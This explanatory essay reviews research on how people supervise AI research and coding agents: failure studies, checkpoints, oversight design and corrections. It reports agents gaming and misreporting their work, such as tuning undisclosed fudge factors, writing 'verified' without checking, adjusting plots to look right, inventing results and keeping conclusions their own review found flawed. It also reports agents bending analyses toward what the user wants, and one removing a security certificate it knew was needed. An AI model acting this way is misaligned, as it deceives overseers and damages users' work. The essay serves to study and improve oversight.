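*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of where these failures come from. It introduces AutoResearchEval, a set of 100 research tasks from seven scientific fields. Eight combinations of model and scaffold each attempted every task, from the first idea to a report and a review of that report. The 800 runs averaged 92 steps each. Experts read complete runs and sorted the failures they found into 45 patterns. An AI judge with access to the code, logs and data then looked for those patterns in every run.

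In 82.5 percent of runs, the agent found a critical flaw while reviewing its own work and reported the conclusion anyway. In one run, it compared a simple model for forecasting heating and cooling demand with a neural network, and the simple model performed 22.4 percent better. But the network had barely learned anything, and the agent wrote in its review that "the headline finding is therefore uninterpretable". The abstract still opened with the 22.4 percent result. In 72.1 percent of runs, the code didn't match the method described in the report.

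The judge agreed fairly well with experts on 50 runs, but Fei and colleagues have less confidence in the labels for reasoning and self-review, including those behind the 82.5 percent figure. Limits on time and text may have made some agents stop early.

The same patterns appeared in all eight combinations of model and scaffold, so Fei and colleagues attribute them to the model rather than the scaffold. But the study's design can't separate the two, because no model ran in more than one scaffold. Six of the eight models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, and the other two ran in Codex and Gemini CLI, one in each.

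Even a better design wouldn't prove that no scaffold could help. Suppose nurses on five wards all forget the same step, and none of the wards uses a checklist. Their shared mistake says nothing about whether a checklist would work. In the same way, nothing in the runs that Fei and colleagues studied forced the agent to correct a flaw before it submitted the report. They leave open whether such a rule would be enough, but suggest that the system could refuse a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim. (The same caution applies to the small share of variation that Ríos-García and colleagues attribute to the scaffold.)

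Other work suggests that scaffolds can help. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) added checks before each experiment, a lasting memory and a prompt to change direction when progress stalled. Search results improved 1.82-fold on a standard measure in one system, and coherence improved 2.1-fold in another. These figures measure output quality, not how many steps the agents skipped. *AdaPRA* (2026) adds a second agent that checks the first one's code and outputs as well as its trace. In one case, a wrong file path made every test recording load as silence, so the first agent labelled them all "unknown". The trace contained no error, but the second agent's checks led to a correction.

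How often an agent invents results also depends on the model. Fei and colleagues ran six models in Claude Code. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 each invented results in 3 of 100 runs, while Qwen3.7-Max did so in 36 of 100.

### Better instructions or outside checks

These explanations differ on what a supervisor can fix with clearer instructions. The table applies them to the readmissions analysis. None of the studies above tested the remedies against one another.

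| Failure | Likely cause | Would better instructions help? | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent adjusts only for age and reports a full adjustment | A reward for the answer alone | Partly, but the agent may only claim to have followed them | Compare the formula in the code with the report |
| It blames early discharge when the data can't settle the question | Grading that favours guesses | Yes, if they explicitly allow "the data cannot settle this" | Ask an expert whether the evidence rules out the alternatives |
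| It takes dates from the billing table late in the run | A lost instruction | Yes, if the scaffold repeats the rule before that step | Search the code for the billing table |
| It calls a result unreliable, then puts it in the summary | No rule in the scaffold that forces a correction | Perhaps, but asking for a review isn't enough | Block the report until the result or the claim changes |
| It never considers a change in record-keeping | A narrow search for explanations | Partly, if they require a list of alternatives | Have an expert add the missing explanation |

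If agents skip steps partly because of the effort involved, they will probably skip the most laborious ones first. Claude Opus 4.8 did this when it replaced two demanding quantum simulations with an argument. An expert with little time should therefore check the illness adjustment before the simple counts. When an instruction may lose its effect over time, asking for something visible is probably safer than forbidding something. For example, an agent told to "name the table and column that each date comes from" has to produce something the expert can check quickly.

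An expert can also check whether the agent has lost track of an instruction by repeating it immediately before the relevant step and rerunning the step. If the agent now follows the instruction, it had probably lost track of it. If the agent reports that it has complied but the code is unchanged, more reminders are unlikely to help.

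## Watching a run and deciding when to step in

An expert who reads only the finished report finds mistakes after the agent has built on them. Stepping in earlier may be worthwhile because small risks add up over a long run. An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes 20 steps without an error only 36 percent of the time. If checks along the way catch and repair four errors in five, the chance of a lasting error falls from 5 percent to 1 percent a step, and the agent completes all 20 steps correctly 82 percent of the time.

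This assumes that every step matters, that all steps are equally risky, that one error doesn't make another more likely, and that each repair comes before the agent builds on the error. None of these assumptions holds in real analyses. The wrong colour on a chart does no harm, but mistaking the billing date for the discharge date makes the readmission rate wrong, however well the agent does the rest. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict how reliable such agents will be. The percentages above are therefore only illustrative.

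Repairing four errors in five is also a lot to expect from an agent working alone. In tests for *ReflectPO* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B recovered from 19 percent of its mistaken steps during long tool-using tasks. At that rate, the agent in the example would complete all 20 steps correctly 44 percent of the time. Larger models probably recover more often.

### When errors enter a run

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced each of 95 failed runs back to the mistake that led to the failure. The runs came from two public collections, and in each run several agents worked together to answer questions or write programs. For each run, a separate copy of Claude read the whole trace and recorded where the mistake entered, how it spread, whether anything contradicted it and what the agents did about it.

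In the collection that supplied 88 of the runs, the median fault occurred 18 percent of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67 percent of the run. Across all 95 runs, 42 percent of the faults were wrong decisions that an agent made with adequate information, and 26 percent were fabrications, such as the result of a look-up the agent never performed.

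If every step were equally risky, the faults would not come so early. With a 5 percent chance of error at each of 20 steps, the first error in a failed run would come at a median of step 8, or 40 percent of the way through. The opening steps therefore seem riskier than later ones, presumably because that is when an agent decides what the question means and which facts to rely on. Some of the difference may arise because an agent that has gone wrong often repeats itself, which lengthens the run and makes the fault look earlier relative to the run's length.

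In 68 of the 95 runs (72 percent), the trace contained evidence that contradicted the error before the failure. In 60 of those 68 (88 percent), no agent acted on it. In 41 of those 60 runs, the agents never mentioned the evidence, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. For example, one agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, but none of the responses fully removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the problem came back in another form.

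These figures don't measure how often agents ignore evidence, because the study included only failed runs. A run in which the agent used the evidence to correct its mistake would probably have succeeded and been left out. Nobody checked a set of Claude's labels by hand, but humans had separately marked the decisive mistake in the 88 runs. Claude's answer was within one step of theirs in 59 percent of the runs, and in most of the rest Claude put the origin earlier.

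An agent can hold a false belief for a long time, as in another trace that Wang and colleagues describe. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply, even though evidence of the mistake had appeared on its screen twice.

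Coding agents fail in a similar way. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by agents built on seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have replaced. Two people reviewed each trace and settled its labels. In half of the runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7 and could no longer recover by around step 12. The first visible sign of trouble came at a median of around step 16.

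"Unrecoverable" here means only that the agent never recovered on its own. A human who intervenes at step 16 might still save the run, but would have to find the original error and undo about nine steps of work.

### Timing the checkpoints

These results favour a fairly early checkpoint, a set point at which the agent stops until a human has reviewed the work so far. If half of all fatal errors enter in the first 18 percent of a run, and a checkpoint just after that catches and repairs four in five of those errors, it would prevent up to 40 percent of the failures (0.5 × 0.8). The real gain would be smaller, because 34 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied contained a second, unrelated fault that also contributed to the failure.

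One early checkpoint isn't enough, because the other half of the faults come later. In 32 of the 68 runs with contradicting evidence, that evidence was already in the trace when the fault entered, and in the other 36 it appeared only afterwards. An expert at an early checkpoint can catch a belief that conflicts with what the agent has already seen, but someone has to check the belief against the evidence again when more results are in.

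An event is a better trigger for a checkpoint than a step count, because one agent may explore the data for 10 steps and another for 60. The checkpoint only needs to come before the agent has built much on the error. This is probably why the plans in the PAUSE experiments still helped when they arrived more than halfway through a run.

At each stop, the review should focus on the claims the agent is relying on. The expert can ask for these claims, their sources, and any results that conflict with them. Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent reviewer who read the evidence the agents left unused could have caught 74 percent of the failures, and that checking the agents' claims against the original files or web pages could have caught 43 percent. These estimates come from reading the traces, and nobody reran the agents with the checks in place.

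### What a supervisor needs to see

Stopping a run is useful only if the expert can judge the agent's work. In their report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh set out four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge, observation, control and intervention.

Knowledge means understanding what the agent can do and how it tends to fail. The medical director should know, for instance, that it may adjust only for age. Observation means being able to see and interpret the intermediate steps as well as the result. Control means limiting the agent's data, tools and actions, such as by blocking access to the billing table. Intervention means stepping in soon enough to pause, redirect or undo the work.

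Intervention depends on the other three. A pause button doesn't help a director who can't tell that the agent has lost a ward. In the systems Passi and Singh observed, developers tended to provide ways to intervene and neglect knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. (They use "steering" for setting limits and giving guidance before a run, so in their report the word means briefing, not correction along the way.)

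A complete log doesn't guarantee that a person can follow a run as it happens. In one test, five agents in a system called Magentic-One exchanged 90 messages to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The answer was two city names, but the log ran to 7,230 words. Someone monitoring the run live would have had to interpret the log while the agents were still adding to it.

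Even so, the end of a log is worth reading. Wang and colleagues searched 58 failed Magentic-One runs and found that in 26 of them the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those 26 runs, the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

Passi and Singh recommend showing supervisors a few signals that would reveal a serious problem. In their example, the leg-labelling task from the fly laboratory, the lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs' positions over two seconds. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines rise together, something has already gone wrong, and the labels that follow will be unreliable.

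The analysis then converts position to speed, smooths out the noise and applies a cut-off of 20. It labels the leg as on the ground when the speed is below the cut-off and as swinging when it is above. Another plot shows the speed and the cut-off, and shades the periods when the fly is walking, because the labels are misleading when it is grooming or standing still.

The one-frame error between Python and MATLAB may not be visible in either plot. If it shifts both legs by one frame, the legs still alternate. If the camera took 100 frames a second, the shift would be a hundredth of a second, or half a percent of the width of a two-second plot.

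A plot reveals only mistakes that visibly change it. In the hospital, a chart of monthly discharges for each ward would reveal a missing ward. But it would look almost the same if the agent used billing dates, which fall three days after discharge, instead of discharge dates. The laboratory reviewed its runs after they finished, so its example shows which signals are worth watching, but not how well people spot them during a run.

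A supervisor should also give more weight to the agent's queries and outputs than to its explanations, because the reasoning a model shows is an incomplete record of how it reached its answer.

### Approving every action

An expert can approve each action, review the work at fixed checkpoints, or let the agent run and interrupt it when something looks wrong. Approving each action is less safe than it may sound, because people soon stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of its permission requests.

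Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. During a coding session, each of 1,053 paid testers saw one request that researchers had replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automatic filter blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

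Anthropic published these results to support making the filter the default, and the testers had less at stake than people working on their own projects. But the decline over a session is a bad sign for anyone who plans to approve a hundred queries. People approving requests would probably catch even fewer mistakes in an analysis. A dangerous command is visible in the request itself, while a request to join two tables by patient number looks fine to anyone who doesn't know about the leading zeros.

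People examine plans more closely than permission requests. Users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval and 3 percent of its permission requests, though some who reject a plan have surely just changed their minds. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes plan approval as a way to move the user's attention from single steps to the overall strategy, where users most want to apply their judgment. An analysis also needs a later checkpoint for the code and first results, since the agent in the eye study departed from its own plans.

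### Letting the agent run

Experienced users of coding agents increasingly choose free running. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent work without approving its actions in about 20 percent of sessions. For users who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. They also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it stops, and the median is about 45 seconds.)

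Anthropic suggests that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action beforehand, whereas experienced users watch the work and step in when necessary. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more input. The approval and interruption figures cover people who joined after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start.

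The figures also don't measure whether the interruptions were well timed or improved the result. Nearly all the sessions involved software, which users can test. Anthropic notes that the shift away from approvals may be slower, or take a different form, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. The readmissions analysis is one such case.

In 32 percent of interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The agent also stopped by itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This helps only when the agent recognises that it is unsure, which the agents in *AGENTABSTAIN* often failed to do.

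People working with an agent on websites had similar reasons for stepping in. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people as each completed 20 tasks. Participants took over when the agent made a mistake or kept repeating steps, when it did something they didn't want, or when it couldn't operate a page. Often they had not stated the preference it violated. Someone who asked for toothpaste might not think of a brand until they saw the agent's choice. Similarly, the director may not realise that she wants to exclude the maternity ward until she sees it in a list, which is another reason to show her the list early.

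The participants differed widely in when and how often they stepped in. Some hardly ever did, and others did so late and finished the task themselves. A third group often swapped control with the agent, while a fourth made short corrections earlier in the run and then handed the work back. Twenty people are too few to establish four general types, but the differences suggest that people using the same interface will supervise an agent to very different degrees.

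Guo and colleagues then trained models to predict when a user would intervene. In a live test, users rated agents with this ability 36.8 percent more useful. However, the models learned when people do step in, which may not be when they should. If users habitually overlook a wrong filter, an agent trained on their behaviour will learn not to pause there.

Free running has a more basic weakness with silent errors because it relies on someone noticing trouble. In the failed coding runs, the first visible sign usually came after the agent could no longer recover. Free running therefore works best between checkpoints, with a few automatic stops for simple symptoms. A rule that halts the agent after three identical steps would have ended the wait for Alex Turner's reply. Wang and colleagues estimate that rules for detecting stalled work and ending a run could have addressed 40 percent of the failures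 they studied.

### Going back to an earlier step

When an expert finds a problem, most tools only let them continue the run or start again. For *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents. The users found both options too crude, because continuing could spread the error and restarting threw away good work.

VibeTrace displays an agent's trace as a branching diagram. The user can return to any earlier step, add a correction and continue on a new branch, which keeps all the work before that point. One user asked for a web application that suggests meals. He and the agent agreed on its features, but the agent then chose the colours and visual style without asking him. He went back to the step just before it started building and told it to settle the design with him first. The agent kept the agreed features and asked him several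 questions about the design.

The diagram also made traces easier to read. Twenty participants each answered ten multiple-choice questions about what an agent had done and where it had gone wrong, five using VibeTrace and five using an ordinary log. They got 95 percent right with VibeTrace, taking 44 seconds a question, and 76 percent right with the log, taking 100 seconds. The test measured how well participants understood the traces, not whether their corrections would have improved the work. VibeTrace also marks failed actions in red, which helps with crashes but not with silent errors, where no action fails.

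The expert also has to go back far enough. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it. A new branch with a correction is better than a plain restore, but the correction has to address the false assumption. If the director spots strange dates in a chart and only asks the agent to redraw it, the agent will still mistake the billing date for the discharge date.

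For the readmissions analysis, three checkpoints would cover the main risks without asking the director to approve every query.

| When the agent stops | What it shows | What the expert could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first query that calculates a readmission rate | The definition, the tables and date columns, and the source of each assumption | Billing dates in place of discharge dates |
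| After the first rates, before it tests explanations | Counts for each ward, the code for the exclusions, and every stay for one patient | A missing ward, or planned returns still in the count |
| Before it writes the report | Its preferred explanation and every result that counts against it | Early discharge blamed for a change in record-keeping |

Between these points, the agent could run without interruption unless it repeats a failed query three times or needs to change a definition. Nobody has tested this schedule against the alternatives. If the director has time for only one stop, the first is probably best, because many errors will already have appeared and the agent will have done the least work based on them.

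## Correcting an agent during the work

Re-steering is a human correction that changes the course of an analysis already under way. It can fail if the agent agrees with the expert but doesn't fix the underlying fault, or if the agent abandons something correct because the expert objected.

### A physics paper written by prompting

In March 2026, Anthropic published a frank account by Matthew Schwartz, a physics professor at Harvard, of correcting an agent. He had supervised Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, through a research calculation in the last two weeks of December 2025. The calculation concerned the C-parameter, a single number that describes the shape of the debris when electrons and positrons collide. The usual approximations give meaningless results at one point in the C-parameter's range, and the aim was to produce a correct prediction there.

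Schwartz chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself, so he could check every step. He gave the agent only text prompts. He never edited its files or pasted in his own calculations, though he allowed himself to paste in calculations by other models. The work started from a written plan of 102 tasks in seven stages, and the agent saved the result of each task in a separate file.

The first problem was skipped steps. The agent did 7 of the 14 tasks in the first stage, then said it was ready for the second. Schwartz noticed because he had the plan, and he told the agent it had left out half the tasks. It agreed immediately, but in the second stage it tried to merge two tasks into one until he caught it, so the correction hadn't fixed the problem. He also told it to do one task at a time, write a summary and let him look before it continued.

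By the third day, the agent had written a 20-page draft with plots that matched expectations. Schwartz then read it closely and asked the agent to compare it with its task files, and the agent found a wrong formula. When he questioned one particular term, it replied that it had been "just masking the problem". It had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of finding the errors. The agent could fix most of these mistakes once they were found. After a couple more days, Schwartz asked it to double-check the draft and it found nothing else wrong, but the draft still contained serious errors.

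One error was in a plot for which Schwartz had requested an uncertainty band combining three standard sources of uncertainty. The agent dropped one source because it made the band too wide, then adjusted the curve because it wasn't smooth enough. Schwartz says he noticed because the plot looked too good. He doesn't quote a correction for this error, but says he realised that he would have to check every step himself. The plot in the final paper has passed many cross-checks, but it looks similar to the fake one, so someone who judged by appearance could have approved either.

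The worst error was in the central formula, on which all the later results depended. The agent had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz missed the error at first. He spent hours confirming where the fault was, but a short instruction was enough to fix it. He told the agent that its "collinear sector" (the part of the formula that covers particles flying in nearly the same direction) was wrong, and that it should "derive and calculate a new jet function from first principles". The agent corrected the formula and recalculated the quantities that depended on it.

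That fix worked, but the equations and code had more bugs. Schwartz found them by asking the agent to run the standard cross-checks in his field, one at a time. The agent could do each in about five minutes but needed him to tell it which ones to run. Getting the results right took about a week.

These corrections were easy for Schwartz to word, but the diagnosis took hours and depended on his knowledge of the field. When asked in general terms to look for mistakes, the agent stopped finding any while the central formula was still wrong. A supervisor who couldn't have done the calculation would probably have stopped checking at that point.

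### Working rules and their limits

Schwartz ended up with several working rules:

- Keep one file per task and a summary per stage, so that the agent can look results up.
- Before the agent writes each section, make it go through the task files one by one and confirm that it has included every result.
- Forbid phrases such as "this becomes" and "for consistency" when they hide a missing step. The agent must show the calculation or write "I don't know".
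- Ask it to check again until it finds nothing new, because it tends to stop after the first error.

He also had other models check the calculations, though in a few cases all of them missed the same terms.

Even with the rules, the agent still wrote "verified" when it had checked nothing, and Schwartz says that written instructions helped with this only a little. It once produced documents that were supposed to verify its formulas but contained coefficients that weren't in the paper. It also kept going back to textbook conventions after writing down the different ones that the project used.

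The last weakness he lists is that the agent would eventually give the answer he seemed to want, justified or not, if he made it think hard for long enough. Telling an agent to "check again" is therefore risky. It can uncover a second error, but an agent that has already found every error may invent another.

Schwartz estimates that, even with all this supervision, the project took two weeks instead of the three to five months he would have needed alone. The estimate covers one project, and the company that makes the model published it. The finished paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), credits Claude with all the calculations and Schwartz with directing the work and validating the results. That statement does not show how many of the calculations were wrong before he stepped in.

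### Fifteen problems in 57 sessions

*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a project that, unlike Schwartz's, had a reference answer. Nguyen, also a physicist, supervised Claude Code while it wrote a program that predicts how galaxies cluster, and tested the results against an established program. The work took 57 sessions over 12 working days, and Nguyen recorded 15 problems.

The agent resolved ten of the problems alone. Most were slips such as wrong units, incomplete tables of numbers or wrong grid spacing. When a test failed, the agent compared intermediate values with those from the reference program until it found the cause. It solved two more problems faster because Nguyen noticed that a result was the wrong size. The tests had missed this because they compared only the shape of a curve.

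The other three needed Nguyen's judgment. The first began when six of the program's nine outputs were wrong by 8 to 86 percent. Sound waves in the early universe left ripples in the distribution of galaxies, and the movement of matter blurs them. In these six outputs the amount of blurring depends on direction, but the agent had built the code as if the blurring were the same in every direction. The agent spent 33 sessions adjusting coefficients within that structure, and each change improved one output and made another worse.

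Nguyen first tried a general prompt, telling the agent that "the current architecture may be the wrong frame" and asking it to reconsider instead of tuning coefficients. The agent defended its design and kept tuning. Nguyen then told it that the blurring depends on direction, which was the idea it had missed. The agent recognised that a second version of the calculation in the reference program, which it had studied in the first sessions, handled this. It rebuilt the code in a single session, and the errors fell to between 1 and 2 percent.

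To remove the remaining error, the agent multiplied one term by a number, tried values between 0 and 1, and settled on 0.27. Every test passed. The project's written rules had banned "fudge factors" from the start, but the agent treated the number as a free parameter in an existing formula and didn't report it. Nguyen asked what the number corresponded to in the theory, or whether the agent had copied it from the reference program. The agent confirmed that it was in neither. Setting the number to zero raised errors above 1 percent again, so it had been compensating for a fault elsewhere. Nguyen then pointed out that the same term needed the direction-dependent blurring too. Three lines of code replaced the number, and all nine outputs passed without any tuned values.

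Nguyen had required tests at several sets of cosmological parameters, not just the standard one. Those tests didn't catch the patch, but the question about its meaning did. The question was also good because it didn't suggest an answer, so the agent could have replied with a derivation if there had been one.

The count of ten is slightly high, because the paper's list of events contains only nine ordinary bugs that the agent fixed alone. The tenth event is either a change to how one test measured error or, by the tally in the appendix, the agent's own introduction of the 0.27 patch. Nguyen acknowledges that a stricter count would give 13 or 14 events in total.

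The study's bigger limits are that it covers one project and that Nguyen relied partly on memory to establish who had proposed each fix. Nguyen stepped in only when the agent was stuck, and so recorded no case in which the supervisor was wrong and the agent right. No one tried pointing the agent to the second version of the calculation without explaining the physics, which might have been enough.

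### How often people correct agents

Larger studies show how common corrections are, although nearly all concern coding. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* from software developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after 45.7 percent of turns by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. They interrupted it in 4.5 percent of turns, so most correction happens after the agent has stopped.

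The agent asked for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns. Baumann and colleagues note that this is much lower than the rate Anthropic found in its own study of autonomy. A language model labelled the messages, and developers who publish their logs may not be typical. Pushback also doesn't prove that the agent was wrong, since users make mistakes and change their minds.

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much correction different agents need. The researchers turned 109 recorded coding sessions into repeatable tasks and had a language model play the original user. The simulated user spoke up only when the agent's work gave it a reason to. Each explicit correction counted as 1 and each gentler hint as 0.2, so a run with one correction and two hints scored 1.4.

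Claude Opus 4.8 received the least correction, with an average score of 1.38, and solved 63 percent of the tasks. MiniMax-2.7 received the most, with an average of 2.17, and solved 40 percent. Across all seven models, the correlation between the correction score and the success rate was −0.92. Stronger agents need less correction, but part of this correlation is to be expected, because an agent that makes more mistakes gives the user more to correct. The score also measures the correction an agent received, not how much it would have needed to succeed. Even with a user there to correct it, the best of these agents failed more than a third of the tasks, though newer models have since overtaken it.

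The person's knowledge also seems to matter. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model rated each user's expertise in the task at hand rather than in programming. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce. "Verified success" required both a judgment that the user had achieved their goal and firm evidence, such as passing tests.

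When sessions ran into trouble, novices reached verified success in 4 percent of them and experts in 15 percent. Novices also gave up more often, with 19 percent of their troubled sessions failing without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. These comparisons adjust for the type, value and subject of the task, the month, and whether the user worked in software.

They are still only correlations. One of the signs the model used to rate expertise was whether the user tended to correct the agent or the agent tended to correct the user. A person who happened to correct the agent successfully could therefore look more expert because the session went well. And even with an expert in charge, 85 percent of troubled sessions didn't reach verified success. (Many of them did achieve part of the goal.)

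### Agents that give in

Corrections can also do harm, even when the person says nothing false. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) tested whether a hint about the desired result is enough to change an agent's analysis. They generated five years of price data for 50 hospitals, 18 of which merged with others, so they knew the true effect. Prices rose gradually by 7 to 10 percent in three of the six departments and didn't change in the rest, for an average rise of about 4.2 percent by the end of the period. A sound but simple analysis that averages over the whole period gives about 2 percent.

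Fourteen models analysed the data under three prompts. In the first, the user wanted "to determine whether" hospitals raise prices after a merger. In the second, the user wanted to show that they do, and in the third, that they don't. Most models ran 30 times with each prompt. The researchers then repeated everything with the same data relabelled as shop revenue, bringing the total to 2,160 runs.

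The better models generally moved their estimates towards the result the user wanted. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported a much smaller effect when the user hoped to find none. To compare models, Allen and Peterson divided the drop by the estimate under the neutral prompt. For example, an agent that reported 2 percent under the neutral prompt and 0.5 percent when the user hoped to find no effect would score (2 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. The models that were most accurate under the neutral prompt tended to have the largest drops. Allen and Peterson suggest that a model that can identify several defensible analyses, and can infer what the user wants, has more ways to produce that result.

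The trade-off calls for caution because it rests on 14 models, all now old, and because stability is of little use in a model whose neutral estimate is wrong. In the average estimates, a conclusion of "no effect" counted as zero, so some of the drop could come from agents that described a similar number differently. Another possible objection is that "I want to show" is a request for an argument, which the agents supplied. Allen and Peterson reply that an agent can present a case favourably without changing its estimates. For re-steering, the main limitation is that the study put pressure on the agents only in the opening request, not partway through the work.

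Pressure towards doubt can be just as damaging. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) gave a model four summaries of statistical results and asked for a report on each in four ways. The table shows how many of the 30 reports in each case had a wrong factual conclusion.

| What the data showed | Neutral request | Request for honesty | Request to find support | Request for brutal criticism |
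|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| An apparent effect with another cause | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, in a large enough sample | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Too little data to tell | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

The request for brutal criticism included an instruction to focus only on weaknesses, so the model was partly doing what it was told. But an expert who asks an agent to criticise its own finding harshly might not realise that this can make it abandon a correct one. The 100 percent figure is stranger, because the model was asked to find support for an effect and mostly declined to claim one, but then overstated the opposite conclusion by reporting a reliable finding of no effect. Another model did the scoring and was given the correct interpretation.

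*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) also found that prompts nudging the agents towards confirming a result didn't reduce their overall accuracy, and Codex's improved. But on tasks where the agents should have reported missing data or code, Claude Code's accuracy fell from 100 to 70 percent and Codex's from 90 to 60. The medical director's question may also be unanswerable, since the hospital's records may not be enough to separate the causes.

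### Telling a right correction from a wrong one

An agent that never gives in would be no better, because nobody could correct it. An agent should give in more readily to a user who is right than to one who is wrong. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having a simulated user challenge both the correct and the incorrect answers of seven models. The user pushed for a different answer in the same way each time, without giving reasons.

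They scored each model with a measure from signal detection theory, d′ = z(H) − z(F). H is the share of cases in which the model gives in to a user who is right, and F is the same share for a user who is wrong. The function z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. A model that gives in 80 percent of the time when the user is right and 25 percent when the user is wrong scores 0.84 − (−0.67), or about 1.5. A model that gives in 95 percent of the time when the user is right and 80 percent when the user is wrong scores only about 0.8, although it accepts more of the valid corrections.

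The two GPT-6 models did best, with scores of 1.5 to 1.8, and gave in to a wrong user at most 25 percent of the time. Llama 3.3, a much older model, gave in at least 96 percent of the time whether the user was right or wrong. More forceful wording made little difference, and nearly all models were most likely to give in at the user's first objection. Citing a textbook that the model couldn't look up had more effect, making five of the seven models more likely to give in and four of them worse at telling right users from wrong ones. An expert who supports an objection with "the literature is clear on this" may therefore get agreement without any new analysis.

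These were mostly exam questions, so there was no existing analysis to damage. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested something closer to a correction in the middle of a project. They gave 14 models 365 tasks in which the agent inherited or completed a correct piece of work and was then falsely told that this work had caused a later problem. The agent had evidence that supported the work but could not get the facts that would have disproved the accusation. The correct response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing facts.

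Agents damaged the work in 12.5 percent of runs with Claude Sonnet 5 and up to 60 percent with MiniMax-M2.7. In one case, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that there was no replacement and that removing the certificate would shut down secure connections, then removed it anyway. Stronger models did less damage overall, but when they caused damage, they had often cited the evidence against it first. This resembles the failed runs in the previous section, where agents acknowledged a contradiction and carried on.

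Telling an agent to change its work only when there is evidence helps it resist false criticism, but can also make it reject valid corrections. When Mao and colleagues required new, checkable evidence before the agent could undo finished work, the damage rate fell from 42 to 13 percent across two models and four scaffolds. But every accusation in their test was false, so an agent that rejected all criticism would have had a perfect score. Basta and colleagues tried a similar instruction with users who were sometimes right. When the user claimed to be an authority, the rate at which Llama gave in to wrong users fell from 97 to 11 percent, but the rate at which it accepted valid corrections also fell, from 99 to 38 percent. GPT-6 Luna also accepted fewer corrections from both kinds of user, and became no better at telling them apart.

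An expert who puts such a rule in the briefing therefore has to give evidence when correcting the agent. Just saying "that's wrong" may no longer work, even if the expert is right.

### Wording a correction

The two physics projects and the experiments suggest that a correction is more useful when the person names the faulty step, asks for a derivation, and doesn't reveal the answer they hope for. Researchers have tested some of these practices.

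The first rule has the most direct evidence. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) planted errors in a model's answers and had a simulated user complain. Gemini 3 Flash dealt with the error 90.9 percent of the time when the user pointed out what was wrong, 84.9 percent when the user said only that the answer was wrong, and 81.7 percent with no feedback. *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how a vague complaint can do harm. A small model had used the right strategy on a maths problem but counted one case twice at the end. A general suggestion to try another approach made it abandon the strategy and introduce a new error. When the critique confirmed the first four steps and identified the double counting in the fifth, the model changed only that step and got the right answer.

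Naming the step may not be enough, however. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) had two small models play 50 text-based games in which software rejected invalid moves. The success rate rose by 42 to 44 percentage points when the feedback gave the location of the error, the value found there and the permitted alternatives. Without the alternatives, most of the gain disappeared. The general prompt in Nguyen's project failed in a similar way, since it pointed to the code's structure but offered nothing to replace it.

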